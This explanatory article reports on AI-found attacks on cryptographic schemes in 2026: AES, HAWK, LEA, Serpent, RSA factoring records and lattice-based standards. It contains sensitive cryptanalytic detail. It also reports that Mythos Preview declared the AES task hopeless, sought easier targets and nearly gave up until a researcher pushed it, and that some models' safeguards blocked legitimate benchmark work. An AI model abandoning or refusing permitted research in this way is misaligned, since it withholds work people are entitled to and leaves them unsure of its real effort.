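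In the AES version, the table describes four rounds in the middle of the cipher. The attacker encrypts sets of 256 related texts, so that one byte entering the middle rounds takes each of its 256 possible values. The corresponding values of one byte leaving those rounds form a list. Four rounds of AES can produce only a tiny fraction of the 2^2048 conceivable lists, and the attacker computes the relevant ones in advance. The attacker then guesses the parts of the key that affect the outer rounds, uses each guess to undo those rounds, and looks up the resulting list in the table. A match means the guess is almost certainly right.

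### How the Möbius Bridge removes a guess

One of the key bytes that the 2013 attack has to guess lies behind a single S-box, and the attacker has to try all 256 values of it for every combination of the others. The S-box is not a random table. It takes the reciprocal of each byte, in a special arithmetic with only 256 numbers, and then applies a fixed and fairly simple transformation. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, show that this leads to the equation

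g = s² · d⁻¹ ⊕ s

Here, d is a value from the precomputed list, g is the matching value the attacker works out from real ciphertexts, ⊕ is addition in the special arithmetic, and s is an unknown byte that stays the same for the whole list. So the attacker's values are the reciprocals of the precomputed ones, all multiplied by one unknown number and shifted by another. Mythos Preview called this relation the Möbius Bridge.

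The attacker can get rid of both unknowns by comparing a property that multiplying and shifting don't change. In ordinary arithmetic, for example, multiplying 1, 2 and 4 by 3 and adding 5 gives 8, 11 and 17. In both lists, the second gap is twice the first. If the table stores a fingerprint built from ratios between gaps, the attacker can find the right entry without guessing the byte. The fingerprint must also ignore the order of the values, because the attacker doesn't know what order they are in.

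The bridge reduces the number of lookups by a factor of 256, from 2^96 to 2^88, but each lookup needs a more complicated fingerprint. Nasr and Carlini measure the work in S-box lookups and count 160 of them as one AES encryption.

| Attack | Fingerprints to compute | Cost of each, in S-box lookups | Total, in AES encryptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 attack | 2^96 | 1,280 | 2^99 |
| Bridge, simplest version | 2^88 | about 2^19 | 2^99.7 |
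| Bridge, compact tables | 2^88 | 1,690 | 2^91.4 |
| Bridge, all shortcuts | 2^88 | 388 | 2^89.3 |

The simplest version is slightly slower than the attack it was meant to improve. Most of the gain therefore depended on reducing the computation needed for the fingerprint, which the model also worked out how to do. The versions in the last two rows are about 190 and 840 times faster than the 2013 attack, which Anthropic rounds to 200 and 800. The higher figure relies on reusing stored results, and the usual way of counting may underestimate the work that takes.

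### Why 2^105 texts keep the attack on paper

The bridge does not reduce the amount of data the attacker needs, which is still 2^105 chosen plaintexts, all encrypted under the same key. Transmitting that many blocks at a terabyte a second would take about 20 trillion years, according to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026). Even with all that data, the attack succeeds only about 63% of the time, and it applies only to 7-round AES, which nobody uses.

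Data already made up the largest part of the attack's total, so making the rest 800 times faster hardly changes it. Nasr and Carlini also describe a version that uses more tables and less data, so data, time and memory are each about 2^96. The best balance of the three for the 2013 attack was 2^99. By that stricter measure, the improvement is a factor of about 6.5.

The attack on HAWK was therefore the more important result. It changed the outcome of a standards competition, while the AES attack improved on a theoretical record that had stood for 13 years.

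### The model that didn't want to try

Anthropic estimates that each attack cost about $100,000 at its prices for using the model.

Several copies of Mythos Preview worked together on the HAWK attack, using mathematical software and published papers. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy rejected the key idea too early, but another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. Finding, programming and checking the attack took about 60 hours.

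The AES work began badly because the model treated the task as hopeless, not because it refused on safety grounds. One early run ended with the message that "there's nothing easy to find" in the most studied block cipher in existence. A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try. The model then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas and made some progress on six-round AES.

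The researcher then asked, "why not do aes-128 r7?" Over the next three days, the model needed three more substantial prompts. In these, the researcher asked for new attacks instead of the simple ones it was looking for, told it not to switch to another cipher, and finally encouraged it. The idea for the bridge came three days into this work, and refining it took a few more days. By the end, the model had written about a billion tokens.

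Anthropic (2026) released a record of the session that the model itself had rewritten for readability. According to this record, the model was asked to find a new family of attacks as important as differential cryptanalysis, a technique behind many of the attacks on modern ciphers. It instead improved an existing family, which was a much more modest result.

Nasr and Carlini call the discovery fully autonomous. That is a fair description of the mathematics, since none of the published prompts contains a cryptographic idea. But a person chose the cipher and the number of rounds, and repeatedly stopped the model from giving up or doing something easier. Judging whether the answer was right was much harder than writing the prompts, which anyone could have done.

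### What running code proves

Two researchers who weren't trained as cryptographers spent nearly a month gaining confidence in the AES attack. At the $500,000 annual salary the DeepMind team assumed for its security experts, a month of both researchers' time would cost about $83,000, nearly as much as finding the attack cost.

The attack on HAWK was far easier to check. Anyone can generate a new HAWK-256 key pair, give the program the public key and see whether it returns a private key that produces valid signatures. This doesn't require understanding the mathematics or trusting Anthropic. A mistake anywhere in the reasoning would probably make the program fail.

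Nobody can run the AES attack, so Nasr and Carlini tested it in parts:

- They ran the whole attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried.
- On real seven-round AES-128, they recovered 50 keys out of 50, but took two shortcuts. They built only the table entry that should match, and used the secret key to pick out the rare pair of texts that the attack would otherwise have to find among 2^105.
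- For one key, they tried all 2^32 values of four of its bytes. Only the right value matched the table entry.
- They wrote a proof that false matches are rare and had the proof checker Lean verify it. The proof assumes that wrong guesses produce random-looking lists.

These tests make a serious error in the bridge very unlikely. The claimed speed depends more on reasoning, because it comes from multiplying the amount of computation measured for one step by a calculated number of steps, and no experiment can confirm that number at full size.

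An earlier paper, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026), described an algorithm that would recover HAWK keys in polynomial time if four unproved assumptions about numbers hold. That would be much worse for HAWK than Anthropic's attack, because longer keys would give little protection. But the paper offered only a theoretical argument, and HAWK stayed in the competition until Anthropic's attack, which was slower in theory but came with a working program.

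The HAWK program proves that the attack works on HAWK-256, but Straznickas and Weis have not tried it on HAWK-512. The estimate of how much computation breaking HAWK-512 would take combines a mathematical proof with a model of how fast computers can search lattices.

Anthropic expects human researchers will struggle to check models' results. This will slow down academics and standards bodies more than criminals, who have no use for an attack that takes 2^89 operations and can test a practical one by trying it.

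### LEA and Serpent

Mythos Preview also found attacks on two other shortened ciphers, and these can be run. One of the ciphers is LEA, which has 24 rounds and is designed for small, low-power devices. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 work. The new one needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts (about 17 gigabytes of data) and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic is much more confident in this attack than in the one on AES because it can pick a random key and check that the program recovers it. Anthropic had not yet worked out why some keys are harder to recover than others.

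Serpent was a finalist in the competition that AES won. Mythos Preview found a practical way to recover the key when Serpent is shortened from 32 rounds to six, where published attacks needed more than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts and 2^90 decryptions. Neither this attack nor the one on LEA threatens the full ciphers, since Serpent has 26 more rounds than the version attacked and LEA has 11 more. The model also sped up attacks on Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1, but by less than a factor of ten.

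The attack on LEA is more impressive evidence of skill at breaking ciphers than the attack on AES. It cut the computation needed from far more than any computer could do to an amount an ordinary desktop can handle. But far more people have tried to break AES, so the LEA record was probably easier to beat.

### CryptanalysisBench

To measure how often a model can break cryptographic algorithms, Fluri and colleagues, who include researchers from Anthropic and several universities, built a benchmark of 191 tasks. Nearly all use algorithms submitted to past NIST competitions, so nobody planted the weaknesses. In 49 tasks, the algorithm has a known practical attack. The other 142 have no published attack fast enough to use in the test, and the model attempts each one at full strength and in three weakened versions. A further set contains shortened versions of widely used ciphers, including seven-round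 AES, as a long-term goal.

The model gets the source code and must write a program that breaks the algorithm. A separate program holds the secret key and responds only to queries that the threat model allows. The benchmark then runs the attack again with fresh keys. If guessing would succeed half the time, the attack must win at least 17 of 20 games, which guessing alone would achieve about once in 800 attempts.

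Fluri and colleagues gave each model two attempts at every task:

| Model | Known practical attack (49 tasks) | No known practical attack, easiest version | Hardest weakened version | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 32 solved | 14.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 solved | 22.1% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 solved | 17.1% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 solved | 19.3% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
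| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 solved | 35.7% | 16.9% | 8.9% |

The scores date from July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. The models may have reproduced some of the known attacks from their training data. To check for this, the benchmark includes AIMer, a Korean signature scheme whose core function was broken by an attack published only in May. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 can't have been trained on that paper, but each found attacks of its own in at least one setting. None of the three reproduced the paper's best method.

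In the full-strength column, the models together broke 14 algorithms that had no known practical attack fast enough for the test. Ten broke because of errors in the reference code, two because of gaps in the specification, and only two because of a flaw in the design. A successful program proves that the attack works on that code, but someone still has to read the program to learn whether the flaw is in the algorithm or in its implementation.

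One of the two design flaws was in SpoC, an encryption scheme from NIST's competition for small devices. SpoC skips a scrambling step when the message and its accompanying data are both empty. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found that an attacker who can request two encryptions, one of an empty message, can recover the whole 128-bit key. The other flaw was in KINDI, a scheme for agreeing on secret keys. Its designers left out a standard check because they had a proof that it was unnecessary. Mythos 5 found an error in the proof and used it to recover the key. NIST chose neither scheme as a standard, which may be why nobody had reported these flaws before.

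When the models failed, they had usually found the right weakness but run out of time while writing a program to exploit it. No model broke SIKE, for example, although human researchers had broken it in an hour on a laptop. More time or computing power might raise the scores considerably.

Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked the work. Safeguards are little obstacle on an open model such as GLM-5.2. It was the weakest of the five models they tested, but it still broke nearly two thirds of the algorithms with known practical attacks.

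## Factoring RSA numbers with AI help

In September 2026, AI agents helped two people set factoring records with RSA-260 and RSA-896, the largest numbers of their kind that anyone had factored. Unlike the attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES, this work needed no new mathematical ideas. It used a method that mathematicians had developed by the early 1990s. Factoring matters because anyone who can factor the number in an RSA public key can work out the private key.

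### How factoring reveals a private key

To create an RSA key, a computer picks two large prime numbers and multiplies them. It publishes the product, N, and keeps the primes secret. With the tiny primes 3 and 11, it works like this:

- The public key is N = 3 × 11 = 33, along with an exponent, here 3.
- The private key is an exponent that undoes the public one. The owner computes (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and looks for a number that, multiplied by 3, is one more than a multiple of 20. The number 7 works, since 3 × 7 = 21.
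- To encrypt the message 4, a sender computes 4³ = 64 and keeps the remainder on division by 33, which is 31.
- To decrypt it, the owner computes 31⁷ and again keeps the remainder, which is 4.

An attacker who factors 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and then the private exponent 7, just as the owner did. Most websites that use RSA have 2,048-bit keys, in which N, the product of the two primes, has 617 digits. A computer can multiply the two primes in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from an N of this size.

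### The number field sieve

Testing possible factors one by one is hopeless. Both prime factors of RSA-260 have 130 digits, and there are more than 10^127 primes of that length. Faster methods look for two squares that leave the same remainder on division by N. To factor 1,649, for example, take the first few whole numbers above its square root, square them and subtract 1,649:

41² − 1,649 = 32 = 2⁵
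42² − 1,649 = 115 = 5 × 23
43² − 1,649 = 200 = 2³ × 5²

Dividing 41² and 43² by 1,649 leaves remainders of 32 and 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². Dividing 41 × 43 = 1,763 by 1,649 leaves a remainder of 114. So 1,649 must divide 114² − 80², which equals (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

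Lines like the first and third, where the result splits entirely into small primes, are called relations. The method in this example is the quadratic sieve, which Januszewski and Heinrichs (2026), in *CUDA-MPQS*, used to factor a 155-digit number on graphics chips (GPUs). They note that the number field sieve overtakes it at around 100 to 110 digits. The number field sieve has three main stages:

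1. Choose polynomials. These are two formulas, linked through N, that produce the numbers to split. Good polynomials produce smaller numbers, which are more likely to split into small primes.
2. Collect relations, also called sieving. The program searches a huge range of inputs for those where both formulas give numbers made of small primes. Thousands of machines can each search a different part of the range.
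3. Solve a large linear system. Each relation becomes a row of 0s and 1s that records which primes appear an odd number of times. The program looks for a set of rows in which every prime appears an even number of times overall, as 2 and 5 did in 32 × 200. This stage is harder to divide, because the machines have to keep exchanging results.

A final calculation with square roots then gives the factors.

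### Two records in 16 days

RSA Security published a list of challenge numbers in 1991 to encourage research on factoring. Cook warns in *New RSA number factored* that the names are confusing because some give the number's length in decimal digits and others give it in bits. RSA-260 has 260 digits, while RSA-896 has 896 bits, or 270 digits.

| | RSA-250 | RSA-260 | RSA-896 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 829 bits | 862 bits | 896 bits |
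| Factored | February 2020 | 3 September 2026 | 19 September 2026 |
| By | A French and American research team | Eric Lu of Cognition, with the AI agent Devin | Steve Weis of Anthropic, with Claude |
| Computation | 2,700 core-years | 13.4 GPU-years | About 30 GPU-years |
| Duration | A few months | About two weeks | 10 days |

A core-year is one processor core running for a year, and a GPU-year is the same for a graphics chip. The RSA-250 team used tens of thousands of machines around the world (*New record set for cryptographic challenge*, 2020). Sieving took 2,450 core-years, and solving the linear system took 250 (Schneier, *RSA-250 Factored*, 2020).

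Lu factored RSA-260 with the number field sieve, according to the summary of his 9 September technical write-up in Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. He used a heavily modified version of CADO-NFS, the free software behind the RSA-250 record, and moved the computationally demanding parts to GPUs. Choosing polynomials took 643 GPU-days, sieving took 3,813 and solving the linear system took 467. The sieving produced 8.3 billion different relations, which he reduced to a system with 656 million rows. When he announced the factor on X, Lu had joked that he used "good old paper and pencil". His method was also quite different from the guess in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that he had tested random primes, apparently without AI.

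Lu estimates that the computation was worth about $414,000 at market prices, though he ran it on spare capacity. He also estimates that his sieving cost about a tenth of what it would have cost with the best previously public methods.

Weis factored RSA-896 with another GPU version of CADO-NFS, made with Claude, on up to 2,048 GPUs. At Lu's price per GPU-day, 30 GPU-years would cost about $930,000. According to MathWorld's *Headline News* (2003), RSA-896 once carried a $75,000 prize, which is less than a tenth of that estimate.

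### What the AI agents did

Neither Lu nor Weis reported any new mathematics. Devin helped Lu write and speed up the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the computation. Claude helped Weis adapt existing software to GPUs. Running parts of the sieve on GPUs wasn't new either. In 2014, *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* reported running one step of relation collection on a GPU.

Still, this kind of engineering is difficult. Januszewski and Heinrichs, who also used AI coding tools, describe a counter in their program that could hold values only up to 255. That was enough for a 140-digit number, but at 155 digits the best candidates reached about 277. The counter overflowed, and the program silently discarded an estimated 98–99.5% of them. Someone has to notice such errors and understand the algorithm well enough to find the cause. As far as Januszewski and Heinrichs know, nobody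 has published a GPU version of the entire number field sieve, so an attacker would have to build one.

AI agents seem to have made it much easier to set a factoring record. A team of specialists set the 2020 record using CADO-NFS. *Factoring RSA-240 and computing discrete logarithms in a 240-digit prime field* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2021) describes the team's previous record, which also used CADO-NFS, and lists six researchers. The 2020 record stood for six years before two engineers at AI companies beat it within 16 days of each other.

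Hardware and prior experience also contributed to these results. GPUs had improved a great deal since 2020, and both engineers had access to more of them than almost any university. Lu also had some experience, having found a factor of a number with over 25 million digits in 2019. AI plausibly reduced the expertise needed, but by an unknown amount, because nobody has measured how long either project would have taken without it.

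Unlike the attack on AES, these factorizations are easy to check. Anyone can multiply the two factors and compare the product with the published number.

### From 896 bits to 2,048

For large N, the work that the number field sieve needs grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where ln is the natural logarithm. For an 896-bit number, ln N is 896 × 0.6931 = 621.1, and ln ln N is 6.431. The cube root of the first is 8.532, and the second raised to the power 2/3 is 3.458. Multiplying these two by 1.923 gives an exponent of 56.74. The formula is useful only for comparing two sizes, because it leaves out the cost of each step.

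| Length | Exponent | Work compared with 896 bits | GPU-years, if 896 bits takes 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 862 bits | 55.79 | 0.39 | 12 |
| 896 bits | 56.74 | 1 | 30 |
| 1,024 bits | 60.14 | 30 | 900 |
| 2,048 bits | 81.02 | 3.5 × 10^10 | 1 trillion |

The third column is e raised to the difference between the two exponents. For 1,024 bits, the difference is 3.40, which gives about 30. For 2,048 bits, it is 24.28, which gives about 35 billion.

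By this estimate, a 1,024-bit key would take ten months at Weis's pace and cost about $28 million at Lu's prices, which a government or a large company could afford. A 2,048-bit key would cost about $32 quadrillion, nearly 300 times the world's yearly economic output. Weis said that his result doesn't affect RSA-2048, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026). A rumour later spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, but none has publicly claimed to have done so.

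The formula ignores lower-order terms, which matter less as N grows but still affect the result at these sizes. This causes little error when the two numbers being compared are close in size. The formula predicts 12 GPU-years for RSA-260, and Lu needed 13.4. Starting from RSA-250's 2,700 core-years, it predicts about 540,000 core-years for a 1,024-bit key, within the range of 500,000 to 1,000,000 given in Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026).

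The formula can be far off when the numbers differ greatly in size. Januszewski and Heinrichs report that factoring a 512-bit number takes about 1.2 GPU-days with Lu's methods, while the formula gives about an hour. It therefore overstates how much the work grows between 512 and 896 bits by a factor of about 27, though Lu may not have tuned his software for such a small number. Cook also gives a lower estimate than the formula for a 2,048-bit key, at about 17 billion times the work of RSA-260 instead of 90 billion. But even if the formula overstated the cost of factoring a 2,048-bit key a thousandfold, factoring it would still cost about $32 trillion.

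The formula also omits memory. In theory, the number of rows in the linear system grows roughly as the square root of the total work. A 1,024-bit key would need about nine times as many rows as RSA-260, or nearly six billion, and a 2,048-bit key about 300,000 times as many as RSA-260. The machines must constantly exchange data while solving this system.

The formula describes one algorithm and assumes the hardware and the quality of the code stay the same. Better engineering gave Lu a tenfold saving, but attackers would need ten or eleven such savings in a row to make a 2,048-bit key as easy to factor as RSA-896. A much better algorithm could change this suddenly. Google Research published new factoring results on 25 November, but *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that these algorithms are still subexponential, meaning their work grows faster than any fixed power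 of the key length, and that they don't break RSA.

### Forging signatures without factoring

An attacker may be able to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key. In September 2026, researchers from the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria forged signatures for a 1,024-bit RSA key with about 1,380 core-years of computation, a few hundred times less than factoring the key would take. Хакер reports that they wrote all the code by hand and used no AI or GPUs.

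To carry out the attack, an attacker first needs temporary access to a service that will apply the private key to any number they submit. Ordinary signing software doesn't do this because it adds padding, data in a fixed format, before it signs. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* lists some exceptions, including Cloudflare's Privacy Pass and certain hardware that stores keys for companies. Against Privacy Pass, the attacker would have to request about 2^43 tokens, comparable to a day of Cloudflare's traffic. Even a 2,048-bit key offers only about 90 bits of security against an attacker who has access to such a service.

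Google DeepMind's agents then took this line of research further, working with people from the same two institutions. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) describes two results:

- Padding stops protecting a signature if the attacker controls about half or more of the block that the owner signs. For a 1,024-bit key, this makes forgery about 1,600 times cheaper than with the best earlier attack, which was probably to factor the key.
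- When an attacker factors many 1,024-bit keys together, each additional key costs about a thirtieth of what it did with earlier methods.

These results involved new algorithms, unlike the factoring records. The second result could matter more to a real attacker, since $28 million is a lot to pay for one old key but might be worthwhile for a large collection of them. Neither result threatens properly padded keys of 2,048 bits or more.

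### Who still has a short key?

Factoring a 512-bit key now costs about $100 at Lu's prices, so the computation is no obstacle. Such keys are still protected because few people know how to run the number field sieve well, but AI agents are making that knowledge easier to get. The September records therefore threaten short keys, through an attack that cryptographers have understood for decades.

It is unclear how many short keys remain in use, but old ones can survive in software that nobody updates. In September, TLDR Dev (2026) featured an article by Matthew McPherrin, who had factored the RSA keys of a certificate authority from the 1990s. Certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites, so anyone who holds such a key can impersonate any site to a program that still trusts that authority. Current browsers are unlikely to trust it, but a forgotten machine running 1990s software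 might.

Owners of short RSA keys have an easier remedy than HAWK's designers did, because they can keep the algorithm and use a longer key. By the sieve's formula, a 2,048-bit key takes more than a billion times as much work to factor as a 1,024-bit key, but signing with it takes only about eight times as much work.

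## The theoretical attack on lattice encryption

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points that HAWK also uses. Unreleased Claude models had found the results. The main paper describes a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two lattice standards that the attack on HAWK did not affect. At the key sizes used in practice, the new attack is far slower than older ones, which are already too slow to be practical.

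ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that others can read, and they then use the key with an ordinary cipher such as AES. ML-DSA makes digital signatures. NIST published both standards in 2024 to replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, reports that most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, and that Signal, iMessage and OpenSSH use or support it. ML-DSA is less common so far. Replacing encryption is more urgent than replacing signatures, because an eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them years later.

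### Structured and unstructured lattices

Both standards rely on a problem called learning with errors (LWE). Suppose the secret is the pair of numbers 2 and 5, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder on division by 17. The owner publishes some equations about the secret but shifts some of the answers slightly:

- 3 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 26, which leaves 9, published as 10
- 7 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 19, which leaves 2, published as 1
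- 5 × 2 + 6 × 5 = 40, which leaves 6, published as 6

The attacker sees the multipliers (3 and 4 in the first line) and the published answers. If the answers were exact, two equations would be enough to find the secret. Because they contain errors, the attacker has to find a pair that makes every equation nearly right. That is easy with 289 possible pairs, but nobody knows a fast way to do it with the 768 unknowns of ML-KEM-768, the middle of the standard's three versions. Geometrically, the attacker is looking for the lattice point closest to a point slightly off the lattice.

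In an unstructured lattice, all the multipliers are independent random numbers, so 768 equations in 768 unknowns need 589,824 of them. A structured lattice gets by with far fewer because one row determines several others. For example, four numbers can fill a block of sixteen:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| −4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| −2 | −4 | 3 | 5 |
| −5 | −2 | −4 | 3 |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the number that drops off the end moved to the front and its sign changed. The length of a row is the degree, n, and when it is a power of two, cryptographers call this arithmetic a power-of-two cyclotomic ring. The number of blocks side by side is the rank, k. ML-KEM always uses blocks of degree 256, and ML-KEM-768 has rank 3, so its nine blocks need only 2,304 multipliers. The problem is called Ring-LWE when there is a single block and Module-LWE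 when there are several.

The structure also speeds up the calculations and shortens the messages. FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme of similar strength to ML-KEM-768, needs about 31,000 bytes for a key exchange. Cloudflare's *Prepping for post-quantum* (2025) gives 2,272 bytes for ML-KEM-768 and 64 for an exchange using elliptic curves. Designers accepted the structure for its speed and shorter messages, knowing that an attacker might one day exploit it.

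### What the main paper proves

The main paper gives quantum algorithms for two families of lattices. The one relevant to the standards is module lattices of small rank, which are structured lattices built from blocks like the one above.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers from MIT, Stanford and elsewhere, published a review on the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that a quantum computer could solve certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in a time of roughly

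n^(poly(k) × log n)

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank, such as k². If the rank stays fixed and the degree grows, the exponent grows only as fast as log n. Mathematicians call this quasi-polynomial growth. It eventually outpaces any fixed power of n, but it is far slower than the exponential growth of the earlier attacks.

The new attack uses the structure. Cryptographers already knew that the structure was a risk, but their best earlier attacks didn't use it, according to the official security analysis of Kyber (the design that became ML-KEM), quoted on the cr.yp.to blog (2026).

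Before the paper describing the attack was released, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. After the release, he added that the computation the attack requires also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank, a qualification quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026). The result's importance for encryption may therefore depend on whether someone can improve that part of the attack.

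Anthropic found no better attack using an ordinary computer on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG does mention other recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer, but they take only slightly less than exponential time. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time any program needs to solve certain logic problems.

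### Why a faster attack can be slower

A rough calculation shows how an attack can be better in theory and much worse in practice. If the rank is fixed and P combines every factor in the exponent that doesn't depend on the degree n, the attack takes 2^(P × (log₂ n)²) operations. ML-KEM has n = 256, and log₂ 256 is 8, so the attack takes 2^(64P) operations.

CIRG estimates that, even under assumptions that favour the attacker, breaking ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards, would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. P must therefore be at least about 16. We assume that the best earlier attack takes 2^143 operations, NIST's minimum for its lowest security level, and that the exponent grows in proportion to the degree.

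| Degree | Earlier attack | New attack, with P = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (in use) | 2^143 | 2^1024 |
| 1,024 | 2^572 | 2^1600 |
| 4,096 | 2^2288 | 2^2304 |
| 16,384 | 2^9152 | 2^3136 |

The two attacks need the same number of operations, about 2^2300, when the degree is about sixteen times the one in use. The real crossover is at an even higher degree, because this calculation uses P = 16, the lowest value that fits the group's estimate. The new attack is therefore faster only at degrees where nobody could run either attack.

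ML-KEM gets stronger by raising the rank, from 2 in its smallest version to 4 in its largest, while the degree stays at 256. The higher rank raises P, so the new attack gets much slower. FN-DSA, a third lattice scheme that NIST selected, raises the degree instead, from 512 to 1,024. The new attack becomes more competitive as the degree rises, but Ryan considers all these degrees much too small for the attack to affect security.

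The number 2^1000 has 302 digits. A quantum computer with a billion qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, each performing a billion operations a second, would need about 10^275 years to perform that many operations. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) likewise concludes that the attacks would take longer than the life of the galaxy, on machines that don't exist. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* estimates that they would require billions of reliable qubits, while the largest machines today have a few thousand error-prone ones.

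Some news reports got the number wrong. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that the attack needs at least 2^1000 qubits, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The review group was counting operations, which measure the length of the computation, not qubits, which measure the size of the machine. It gave 2^1000 as an example of a number of operations that would not be enough, not as an estimate of how many the attack needs. If the superscript is lost in copying, the number becomes 21000, which would make the attack sound trivial.

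### What Lean checked

Nobody can run this attack to test it, whereas anyone can run the HAWK program. Ryan told the Wall Street Journal that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target don't exist yet, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

Anthropic published formal versions of the papers' main claims for the proof checker Lean, as Root.cz reports. AI helped write that code too, according to Gigazine's *Anthropicが未公開のClaudeで次世代暗号技術の安全性に疑問を投げかける数学的な研究成果を発表*. Lean checks every step, so a reviewer's mistake can't let a gap in the reasoning through. This is a big advantage over the attack on seven-round AES, which people had to check largely by hand.

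People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the paper. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) cites Anthropic's list of places where the two differ. So Lean has confirmed the main theorems as formalised, but not every claim in the papers.

The review group also had to estimate separately how much computation the attack would need at real key sizes. It used AI models first to optimise the attack and then to make the estimate. The estimate is less certain than the theorem, but it would have to be too high by a factor of more than 2^800 before the new attack matched the existing ones on the smallest version of ML-KEM.

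### Why confidence in unstructured lattices rose

Anthropic said that the main result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. According to MeriTalk, the collection shows how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and it refines estimates of how well existing techniques work.

Results that connect two problems can help defenders. Suppose someone proves that any fast way to break an encryption scheme would also solve an old lattice problem quickly. If experts have tried for decades to find a fast method for the old problem and failed, that is evidence that the scheme is secure. Better estimates of existing attacks also help, though less, because designers can choose key sizes with less guesswork.

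Anthropic's failure to find an attack on unstructured lattices is also evidence, and CIRG treats it as meaningful. A failed search is more informative when the same models have just found something unexpected in a related problem, but its value also depends on how much effort went into it. Mythos Preview nearly stopped work on AES before a researcher prompted it to continue. The review group sensibly asks AI companies to publish which systems resisted attack, what they tried and how much effort they put into each.

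### A surprise, a "nothingburger" or a reason to diversify

One researcher who had reviewed the findings told NPR that the result was a surprise "as a theoretical matter". In Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point called it a "genuine scientific milestone" but agreed that attackers had nothing they could use.

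The attack changed what specialists believe about the mathematical problems beneath two major standards. Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company, called the work a "complete NOTHINGBURGER that scared a bunch of people for no reason", according to The Block. That is a poor description of the mathematics, but it is about right for somebody who only wants to know whether their money is safe today, since Bitcoin and Ethereum don't use lattice signatures.

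Part of the anger was about how the news came out. Anthropic had shown the results to several cryptographers on 16 November. On 29 November, Steve Weis, the Anthropic engineer who factored RSA-896, posted a link to the review group's new website, and people took it as a hint that something terrible had happened. The same day, cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the main paper's title so he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono recovered the title by having AI models guess plausible wordings until one produced the same hash, much as attackers recover weak passwords.

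Cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, also quotes Elliot Glazer's view that keeping this paper secret was unnecessary. The delay protected no users, since nobody could have run the attack, but it gave the reviewers two weeks to study the result so they could publish a careful assessment on the day the papers came out. A short public notice that deployed systems were safe would probably have prevented much of the panic without shortening the review. The secrecy made people suspect that more was coming. They were right, although *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that the weaknesses behind the US government's later warning are separate from these papers.

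Ethereum researcher Justin Drake agreed that the attack was impractical but said that "history points to large constants melting". He wants blockchains to use signatures built from hash functions, which don't depend on lattices. But the shortest standard hash-based signatures take 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA. Hash functions also can't replace ML-KEM, because they offer no known practical way for two strangers to agree on a secret key in public.

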